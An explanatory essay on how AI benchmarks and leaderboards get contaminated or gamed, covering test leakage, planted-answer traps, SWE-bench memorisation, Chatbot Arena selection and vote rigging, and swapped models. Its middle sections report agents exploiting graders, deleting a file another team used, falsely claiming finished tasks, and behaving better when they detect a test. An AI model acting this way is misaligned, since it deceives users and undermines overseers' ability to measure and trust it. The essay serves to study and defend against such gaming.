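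Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers it mostly accidental. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes many public tests. A developer can also train on a test deliberately. Critics accused Meta of doing this with its Llama 4 models, and Meta denied it.

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and a model can solve 60% of questions of this kind. It has also memorised the answers to 50 of the test questions, picked at random.

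- 450 other questions: 60% right = 270
- 50 memorised questions: all right = 50
- Score: 320 out of 500 = 64%

The model would have solved 30 of the 50 anyway, so memorising them adds 20 correct answers, or 4 points. Customers get nothing from those points, because their questions aren't on the test. An honest rival that can solve 62% would rank below this model.

Memorising a tenth of the answers helps weak models most, since they would otherwise have got more of those questions wrong. It adds 8 percentage points to the score of a model that can solve 20% of the questions, and 1 point to the score of a model that can solve 90%. If every developer's training data contains the same leaked answers, the models will look more evenly matched than they are.

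The effect can be much larger when a model trains directly on the test. Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model, on part of a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. It scored 16.1%, a little better than guessing, and 47.5% after one pass of training on the same questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports on even smaller models, trained from scratch on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Contamination raised their scores too, although they had to write out their answers.

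### Markers in test files

Some test makers put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in their files. Honest developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it must have been trained on at least one document containing it.

*Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that five leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have reproduced the canary string from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes that Google likely trained Gemini on a broad set of test data. That is possible, but reproducing the string doesn't prove it, because a model can also learn the string from blog posts about AI testing without seeing any test questions. Google tries to remove text that contains the questions themselves, rather than filtering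 on the string.

The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings don't work against a developer who wants to leak the test. The developer can easily hide the leak by deleting the string before training.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, also looks for near matches, in case a model recites the test's marker with a few characters wrong. The marker has 28 characters, so two wrong characters leave a similarity of about 93%. But 22 of the characters are the test's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens, which a model could guess. Guessing only those gives a similarity of 79%, so a sensible threshold has to be well above this.

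The test's public files and private questions contain the same marker. If a model recites it and its developer never had access to the public files, the private questions must have leaked. But it would be hard to establish that the developer never had access, since anybody can copy public files. Using a different marker in each set would make it easier to tell which one the model's marker came from.

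### Planted wrong answers

DyePack, a method from Cheng and colleagues, is closer to Google's trap. The test maker adds some questions with a distinctive phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and marks a randomly chosen option as correct. A model that trains on the test learns to pick that option when it sees the phrase. Llama-2-7B-Chat picked the planted option 9.2% of the time before training on the test and 97.5% afterwards.

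One phrase isn't enough to accuse anybody. A clean model that tends to pick option A when unsure will match the planted answer whenever that happens to be A, which is 10% of the time with ten options. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several phrases, each with its own random answer. For each phrase, they check whether the option the model picks most often is the planted one. With eight phrases, the chance that a clean model matches at least seven is:

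8 × 0.1<sup>7</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>8</sup> = 0.00000073, or 0.000073%

At that rate, checking 400 clean models would carry only about a 0.03% chance of falsely accusing any of them. A false-positive rate of 1% per model would lead to four false accusations on average. In experiments with five small models on two multiple-choice tests, each model matched at most one of the eight phrases before training on the test and at least seven afterward.

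The guarantee covers only false accusations. The method can still miss cheating if a developer notices the odd phrases and removes them, or if a model was trained on a copy of the real questions from another website, without the phrases. The researchers themselves trained the models on the test, so nobody yet knows how many real cases the method would miss.

### New questions and order tests

A tester can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model's score drops. This works on any model, but small amounts of contamination are hard to detect. In the earlier example, the model would score about 64% on the old test and 60% on 500 new questions, a gap that luck alone can easily produce. A rule that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag this one only about 36% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 1,850 questions in each test.

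This calculation assumes that the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones. If they are even slightly harder, every model will tend to score lower on them, so models that never trained on the leaked answers will appear to have memorised them. Rewording the old questions avoids much of this problem and reduces the role of luck, because each question is compared with its own reworded version. But a clumsy rewording can make a question harder, and a model that memorised the original answer may still give it for the reworded question.

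Order tests use the order in which a test file lists its questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should give it no higher probability than any other. When a tester compares the published order with 999 random ones, such a model has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the published order the highest probability. The tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The method also misses leaked questions that the developer shuffled before training or that appeared separately in the training data.

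### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix that must pass a set of automated tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier test and picked the best. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

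On February 23, 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

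- 35.5% had tests that demanded details the task didn't require, so they rejected many correct fixes.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

This comes to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole test, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score a model was likely to reach through skill alone.

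One task became a test of memory because its automated tests look for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A correct solution that used another name would fail, but a model that had memorised the original fix would use that name and pass.

OpenAI found signs of this in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a setting that the task didn't call for but the hidden tests required, and it roughly identified the later software version that included the setting. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. This doesn't show that memorized answers caused the rise, because older models may have solved some of the same tasks, and a model can sometimes guess a name.

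To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI used a memorisation probe, which tries to get a model to recite a test's contents. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recited a task's description and fix when given little more than the task's ID.

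The questioner had seen the answers, so it could have revealed them to the models it was questioning. OpenAI used a second AI model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI didn't publish an error rate or the number of tasks each model had memorised. It could have estimated the error rate by running the same probe on tasks written after the models' training ended, which none of them could have memorised. Still, the quoted passages are too long and exact to be lucky guesses. OpenAI competes with the developers of the other two models, but its evidence also counted against its own models.

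OpenAI switched to the public part of SWE-bench Pro, another programming test. The same probe found fewer and milder cases there, and no model recited a complete fix. Since those tasks are also public, the advantage may not last.

### Agents that fool the grader

Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without internet access and deletes the later history of each project's code, which contains the human fix. This stops a model from looking up the answer during the test, but not from using an answer it has already memorised. NIST, the US standards agency, calls looking up answers during a test "solution contamination".

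An agent can also pass a task by exploiting the grader, for example by changing the program that checks its work. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of 500 tasks and exploits the grader on 20 of the 200 it can't solve. It scores 64%, the same as the model with 50 memorised answers. On a new set of secret tasks, the memorising model would fall back to about 60%, but the cheating agent would still score about 64%. To catch the cheating, the tester needs a better grader or a review of what the agent did.

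Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps between models could be due to chance, but a gap of 50 points is far too large for that.

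Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Behaviour like this affects customers directly, whereas a memorised test answer just leaves them with a weaker model than they expected. The cheating rate is therefore useful to a buyer in its own right. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

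UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a similar problem in its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and the lowest rate among the five models was 7.8%. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised any score. They are also minimums, because the automated monitor can miss cases.

Instructions and teammates' behavior also affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A tester who lets agents see one another's work may therefore measure how cheating spreads instead of how often each model would cheat alone.

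*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies Google's approach to this kind of cheating by adding a known loophole to each programming task. A program can detect when an agent uses the loophole, so the test doesn't rely on human reviewers or AI judges, who can miss a cheat or mistake honest work for cheating. An agent that finds a different loophole can still go undetected.

### Secret questions and outside checks

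A held-out test, whose questions developers never see, is the most direct defence against contamination. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, and OpenAI now argues for more privately written tests. But secrecy also hides a test's mistakes. Anybody can look up the "get_annotation" task and see that its tests are unfair. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, outsiders would have had to rely on the judgment of its owner, which in 2024 believed the tasks were mostly sound.

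It is also hard to keep test questions secret. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could save them. A developer that can enter many versions of a model can also learn from their scores without seeing the questions.

A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the questions and keep the rest secret. Outsiders can check the quality of the public ones, and a model that does much better on those than on the secret ones has probably trained on them. This comparison works only if the tester divides the questions at random, since otherwise one part may be harder. The tester can also publish each year's secret questions once they are no longer in use, so that outsiders can find any mistakes eventually. Independent reviewers who promise confidentiality could check them sooner.

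All of this takes a steady supply of new questions, which is expensive. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that AI companies are much better at raising scores than anyone is at creating meaningful tests at the frontier.

A company that uses a router can make a small held-out test from its own past work, as long as it hasn't let providers train on those requests. With 200 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A test that size is too imprecise to detect the 4 points gained from 50 memorised answers, but it should detect a public score that overstates a model's performance on the company's work by 20 points.

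## Chatbot Arena: private testing and false votes

New test questions are expensive to write, but users of Chatbot Arena supply them for free. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023, and it is now a company called Arena. Anybody can type a request and vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the rankings only if the voter cast it before seeing the names. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts for the style of the answers.

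Chatbot Arena has no answer key to memorise, but a developer can still enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score, or train on the requests that voters send. Anybody who can recognise a model from its answers can cast false votes for it. Large developers have tested many versions, but no public evidence shows that any of them has arranged false votes.

### Private entries

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames, a practice LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* described early on. The scale of the practice became clearer in April 2025, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 companies.

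Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site and searched them for unreleased models. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from universities. Meta had 16 more on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. Meta ran these tests just before it released Llama 4. According to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered was customised to please voters.

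Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they disclose this interest. They began the audit after noticing that Cohere's model Aya Expanse seemed to appear on Arena less often than rival models. Cohere also entered four private variants to measure the benefit of private testing.

### The best of many entries

Private testing can raise a score even if every entry is the same model. Each rating includes some random error, so a developer that publishes only the highest one tends to publish a rating that is too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten ratings of the same model will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true rating.

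For two evenly matched models, the standard error of a win rate after *n* votes is 0.5/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 votes. One rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000.

| Identical entries | Expected luck of the best one, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
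|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point gap was not evidence that the entries differed. But a developer allowed to choose which score to publish would still choose 1069 and rank four places higher.

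The audit also reported a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The simulated variants differed in true strength, around an average of 1200, so the gain didn't come from luck alone, which would have required a standard error of 65 points (100/1.54). Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily, and the result does depend heavily on that choice. Elsewhere the paper reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, which implies a spread of 27 points (50/1.87).

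A gain this large comes mostly from real differences between variants. When true strength and luck both follow bell curves, each contributes to the expected gain in proportion to its variance. With a total spread of 65 points and a standard error of 11, luck accounts for 11²/65², or about 3%. About 97 points of a 100-point gain would therefore come from choosing a variant that voters prefer.

Arena makes a similar argument in its defence. It estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. It argues that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

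This is right about luck, but it assumes that the variant voters prefer is the one that serves users best. Suppose ten variants differ in real quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and in superficial appeal with a standard deviation of 20. Each gets 1,000 votes. The best-scoring variant will on average be 38 points above the typical one:

- Real quality: 6 points
- Superficial appeal: 25 points
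- Luck: 7 points

New votes would remove the 7 points that came from luck but not the 25 that came from appeal, because the new voters would like the same things as the old ones.

### Unequal access to votes and requests

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of all comparisons. The maximum was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of those models.

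Frequent appearances reduce the uncertainty in a model's rating and give its developer more data, since a company that runs its own model sees every request the model receives. The audit estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Developers can also get more data by entering more variants. Cohere's share of requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

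Arena disputed the audit's figures for open models, saying the researchers had put the share of open-source models at 8.8% when open models accounted for 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that are only open-weight, a total of 38.6%.

To test how much the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They then had GPT-4o judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena.

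| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Such training might work partly because users repeat themselves. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

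Arena pointed out that no humans voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own requests. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from gaming. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a model could get better at answering real people's requests without improving its MMLU score. The experiment shows that Arena data is valuable to a developer, but a fair test of its value to users would need human judges and requests from outside Arena.

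The last complaint was about removals. Arena had officially retired 47 models, but the audit found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing. That included 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 89% of fully open-source ones. Retired models keep ratings based on old requests, which can distort the ratings of models still on the site. In a simulation with four models, the researchers changed the mix of tasks halfway through, and removing one model at that point changed the order of the others. They designed the simulation to show that this can happen, so it doesn't measure how much removals have changed the real rankings.

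### The rules in late 2026

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy on Arena's site in late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer sees private results, and it can withdraw a variant early |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit |
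| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models with uncertain ratings more often | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has adopted the last recommendation and part of the fourth. It has also stopped developers from withdrawing a public model once testing begins. The policy in force in April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let the developer of a public model choose the model's standing instructions during testing. The newer policy no longer mentions this.

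Arena's main response to the selection problem is a warning label. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 18, 2025, under which any model tested anonymously before release is labeled "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. Arena doesn't say how many are enough. The label was still in use on November 22, 2026, when it appeared on two of Google's Gemini 4 models in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026).

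If Arena keeps counting the votes from private testing, new votes shrink a model's lucky advantage but don't remove it. A 17-point advantage from 1,000 private votes would shrink to about 6 points after 2,000 new ones. Counting only votes cast after release would remove it. Arena has done something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

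Publishing every private score would tell competitors about products still in development, so some companies might stop testing on Arena. A better compromise would be to publish how many variants a developer tested and how many votes each received. Readers could then use a table like the one above to estimate how much luck contributed to a score. Arena already helps them a little by giving each model a rank spread, the range of places it could hold given the uncertainty in the scores.

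### False votes

Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite, but it works only if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy. A simple program can do this from the words each model tends to use. A developer can identify its own model even more easily by checking its records for the request.

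Asking a model its name is less useful for rigging votes, because Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity. Arena began applying this filter more consistently in January 2026.

Surprisingly few false votes are needed. Suppose a model has 3,000 honest votes and has won half of them against opponents of equal strength. To gain 10 points, it has to raise its win rate to 51.44%. If *k* is the number of false wins:

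(1,500 + *k*) / (3,000 + *k*) = 0.5144

This gives *k* ≈ 89. Finding the model is harder. To meet it 89 times, the attacker has to go through about 8,900 comparisons if it appears in 1% of them, but only about 260 if it appears in 34%. Showing leading models more often therefore makes them easier to promote with false votes, at least until honest votes build up. With 30,000 honest votes, the attacker would need about 890 false ones.

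An attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in battles where that model doesn't appear, because Bradley–Terry ratings depend on one another. A vote against a close rival lowers the rival's rating, and a vote for a model that the target has often beaten makes those wins count for more. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to show that a few hundred false votes spread across many models could improve a target's rank. Huang and colleagues estimated that changing the rankings would take roughly a thousand votes. Both groups simulated their attacks, so neither showed that the false votes would have got past the live site's defences.

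Later in 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, by a different Huang and colleagues, found that removing two carefully chosen votes out of more than 57,000 changed which model came first. An attacker can't remove other people's votes, but the result does show that first place can mean little. The two leading models were almost tied, so either could reasonably have been first.

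Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and the team proposed adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated programs. These measures make false votes harder to cast, but not impossible. In September 2025 Arena also began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

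Such a filter works well against a careless attacker. An honest voter has about a 0.1% chance of favouring an evenly matched model ten times in a row, so a user who favours it 89 times in a row is obviously cheating. But 30 accounts that each cast three false votes, mixed in with honest votes on other models, would look normal. A stricter filter would catch some of them but also discard votes from honest people with unusual tastes. As with fake spending on OpenRouter, the cost of creating accounts matters more than the number of votes, so requiring an established account is probably the best single defence. It would also exclude some casual visitors, whose requests help keep the test varied.

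### Fake clicks in search

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks. Google played down the role of clicks for years, but in 2023 Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified in the US government's antitrust case about Navboost, a system that uses about 13 months of data on which results people clicked for each query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, also testified that the company avoided confirming its use of such data, partly because people working in SEO might try to manipulate it.

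Clicks are a weaker endorsement than Arena votes in one respect. Searchers see each site's name and position before clicking, and may click on the top result only because it is at the top. But there are far more clicks than votes. The court found that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in more than 17 years. A few hundred false clicks would be a tiny fraction of the total for a popular query such as "dresses".

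A few clicks could matter a great deal for a rare query. Google showed this by accident when it set a trap for Bing, and clicks from about 20 engineers got some of the planted pages into Bing's results. Narrow leaderboards have the same weakness. A ranking for SQL or a less common language has far fewer votes than the overall table, so an attacker needs fewer false votes to change it.

Unlike Google, which chose to keep its ranking method secret, Arena has published its ranking software and part of its data. This lets outsiders check the calculations, but it also lets an attacker practice an attack. Openness is still the better choice for Arena, because researchers used its public data to find these weaknesses. Arena can keep the details of its fraud filter private without hiding how it calculates the ratings.

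### Income from the companies it ranks

Arena makes its money largely by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. It launched this service in September 2025, and by June 2026 the service was bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall quickly if a few large ones left. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

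There is no evidence that paying Arena improves a model's rank. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect the rules. A strict limit on private variants or a requirement to publish every score would make Arena less useful to the developers that test the most, and some of them are probably among its best customers. Outsiders can rerun the published calculations, but they can't check votes that Arena doesn't release. An independent auditor with access to all the votes and a list of paying customers could check whether votes are related to payment.

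Votes now also affect traffic more directly. In February 2026 Arena released Max, a router built on more than 5 million votes. A developer that wins votes by gaming the system could receive more requests from Max, even if nobody reads the leaderboard.

### Ranking good conduct

On October 8, 2026, Arena added a leaderboard called the Alignment Index. It ranks AI agents by how often they misbehave during real work for Arena's users. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists three kinds of behaviour that count against an agent:

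- unauthorised actions, which the user didn't ask for
- false attribution, such as crediting a statement to the wrong source
- deceptive completion, which means claiming to have finished a task when it isn't finished

In the initial ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also had a very low cheating rate in Gray Swan's private tests. The two rankings cover different models and behaviours, so their agreement is only weak support for either.

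A model may behave better when it detects a test, and it has less chance to detect one in real sessions than in a fixed test, because the requests come from people who want the work done. Arena's agent leaderboards also assign models to sessions at random, so no model gets easier users than its rivals.

A public ranking gives developers a reason to care about how their models behave, which until recently had little effect on sales. In *The missing column*, fargento argues that even a poor first benchmark is useful, because developers start competing on it and researchers build better ones. The argument is good as long as developers find it easier to improve a model's behaviour than to hide its faults.

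Hiding false claims may well be easier than avoiding them. Suppose model A falsely claims to have finished 4% of its tasks, and Arena detects three-quarters of these claims. Model B falsely claims to have finished 6% but is more convincing, so Arena detects only 40% of its false claims. The detected rate would be 3% for A and 2.4% for B, so B would look more honest even though it makes more false claims.

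- Model A: 4% × 75% = 3.0% detected
- Model B: 6% × 40% = 2.4% detected

Model B ranks higher, though it deceives users 50% more often. If B's developer then trains it to lower the detected rate, the training will reward more convincing lies as well as fewer lies. Conduct differs from programming and most other things that leaderboards measure, because being bad in the way the test is meant to catch, by deceiving well, helps a model pass.

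A developer could also improve its score by making an agent overly cautious. An agent that asks permission before every step will take few unauthorised actions but much longer to do the work. Arena's separate measures of completed tasks and user complaints should reveal this, provided that buyers look at both.

Even an honest attempt to measure behaviour can reward the wrong thing. Arena's steerability score originally measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. An agent that made 100 mistakes and fixed 90 would have scored 90%, while one that made 10 and fixed 8 would have scored 80%, even though the second agent left the user with 2 unfixed mistakes instead of 10. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026 to give credit for getting things right the first time.

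Ranking models on a few behaviours may also make those behaviours less informative about the rest. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, and found that models that did well on some kinds tended to do well on others. On that evidence, a model that seldom makes false claims is probably trustworthy in other ways too. But by Goodhart's law, the pattern might not hold if developers trained specifically on Arena's three measures.

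Arena could reduce the advantage of hidden misconduct by having people examine a random sample of each model's sessions, including those where its software found nothing wrong. If reviewers found that the software caught 75% of model A's false claims and 40% of model B's, Arena could divide each model's detected rate by the share caught and recover the true figures of 4% and 6%. Reviewers will also miss some of the most convincing lies, so Arena could add tasks it knows are impossible, such as summarising a file that doesn't exist, where any claim of success must be false. Developers would eventually train their models to recognise such tasks, so Arena would have to keep inventing new ones.

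## Cloaking: one version for the test, another for the user

A leaderboard score helps a buyer only if the model tested is the one on sale. Search engines had the same problem with cloaking, in which websites showed the crawler a different version of a page from the one users saw. In model selection, the special version is usually made for a leaderboard or an independent tester.

### BMW's German website

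In early 2006, a search engine that visited the new-car page on BMW's German site, bmw.de, found a page of text. People who opened the same address didn't see that text, because a script immediately sent their browser to a different page. DW's *Google Removes BMW's German Web Site From Search Index* (2006) reports that, according to Google, the text repeated popular search terms such as "new cars" and "used cars". SEO practitioners call such pages doorway pages.

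Search Engine Roundtable's *BMW's German Site Delisted for "Poor Man" Cloaking* (2006) recounts that the blogger Philipp Lenssen had already drawn attention to them. Cutts then announced in *Ramping up on international webspam* that Google had removed bmw.de from its index.

The Irish Times' *Google removes BMW from results* reports that BMW saw no manipulation, because a page full of the German word for "used car" took people to BMW's used cars. Osborne Clarke's *BMW site blacklisting raises issues* describes a better defence from Netbooster, the agency responsible, which said that the site needed separate pages because search engines couldn't read its Java. Cutts told a reader that a text version of a site made in Flash, an animation format, was nothing to worry about. But such a version has the same content as the original, whereas BMW had filled its pages with search terms for the crawler.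 Visitors probably lost little, since they reached a relevant page, but competitors lost out because they had to rank with text that people could see.

BMW took the pages down quickly and asked Google to restore the site. Google wanted to know who had made the pages, and expected assurances that they would not reappear. The site was back by February 8, as Cutts confirmed in *Recent reinclusions*. Owners of small sites complained in the comments that they had waited months without even an explanation. Cutts replied that Google had to weigh removing spam against the needs of people searching for a particular company.

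Search Engine Roundtable's *BMW German Back in the Index* (2006) claimed that BMW was still cloaking, because Google's stored copy of a page still showed the old text. This was weak evidence, because the stored copy may have been out of date. One of Cutts's readers saw a stored copy dated January 28, before the removal.

### Fetching the same page twice

The usual way to detect cloaking is to request a page under two identities and compare the results. Each request includes the name of the program making it, such as Googlebot or Chrome, and a checker can send either name. A careful cloaker also checks the internet address the request comes from, since anybody can claim to be Googlebot but only Google's crawler uses Google's addresses. Google therefore has to make its second request from an address that the site doesn't associate with Google.

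BMW used a cruder method. It sent browsers and crawlers the same file, but only browsers ran the script, so anyone could see the hidden text by turning scripts off. Googlebot now runs scripts too, which makes this method much less useful.

Pages that don't cloak can also differ between visits because of news, advertising or the visitor's country. A checker should first fetch the page twice under the same identity to see how much it normally varies. This check matters even more for language models, which generate text partly at random and rarely give the same long answer twice.

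### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 but attributed it to "an experimental chat version". That version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a different model from the one people got when they downloaded Maverick.

After users questioned the result, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Anyone could then compare them with answers from the model they had downloaded.

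Meta, which had tested many private variants on Arena, told The Verge that it experimented with different versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the name. But Meta did not mention that the score didn't apply to the model people could download. In the statement Willison quoted, Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and promised to change its policies and test the released version.

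The released version came 32nd, according to an April 11 post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AiNews adds that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The low rank shows that voters liked the chat version much more, but not that the released version was worse at programming or mathematics. If Meta had also released the chat version, buyers could at least have obtained the model that earned the score.

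Outsiders could check Maverick because anybody could download it. A company that sells access to a model only through its own servers could enter one version on a leaderboard and sell another, and outsiders would have no file to compare.

### When providers change the model

Many companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, each running its own copy. A provider can cut its costs by compressing the model (storing its numbers less precisely) or by sending some requests to a smaller model. Either change can win it traffic from a router that compares prices.

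Suppose a router has recorded that a model solves 80% of tasks. An honest provider charges 60 cents per million tokens for it. Another provider charges 50 cents but has compressed the model so heavily that it solves only 74%. The router uses the 80% figure for both and picks the cheaper one, so the second provider is chosen on a score 6 points higher than its customers actually get.

### A small test for a swapped model

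An auditor can detect a swap by comparing the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. For example, the auditor can ask both for a random digit. Language models are bad at randomness and produce some digits too often, and these digits differ from model to model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses these differences to tell models apart.

Suppose the auditor asks each source 200 times.

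- Trusted copy: answers "7" 60 times, or 30%
- Provider: answers "7" 36 times, or 18%

If both ran the same model in the same way, the difference would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. The actual gap of 12 points is 2.8 times that, and a gap at least this large would happen by chance about once in 200 such tests.

The test is much weaker if the provider sends only some requests to the substitute. If it sends 10%, "7" should make up 28.8% of its answers instead of 30%. Detecting that gap with the same confidence would take more than 20,000 requests to each source.

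A better clue is an answer that the substitute often gives and the real model almost never does. Let ε be the share of requests that the provider swaps, *t* the chance that the substitute gives a telltale answer, and δ the chance of missing the swap that the auditor will accept. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that this many requests are enough:

*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε · *t*)

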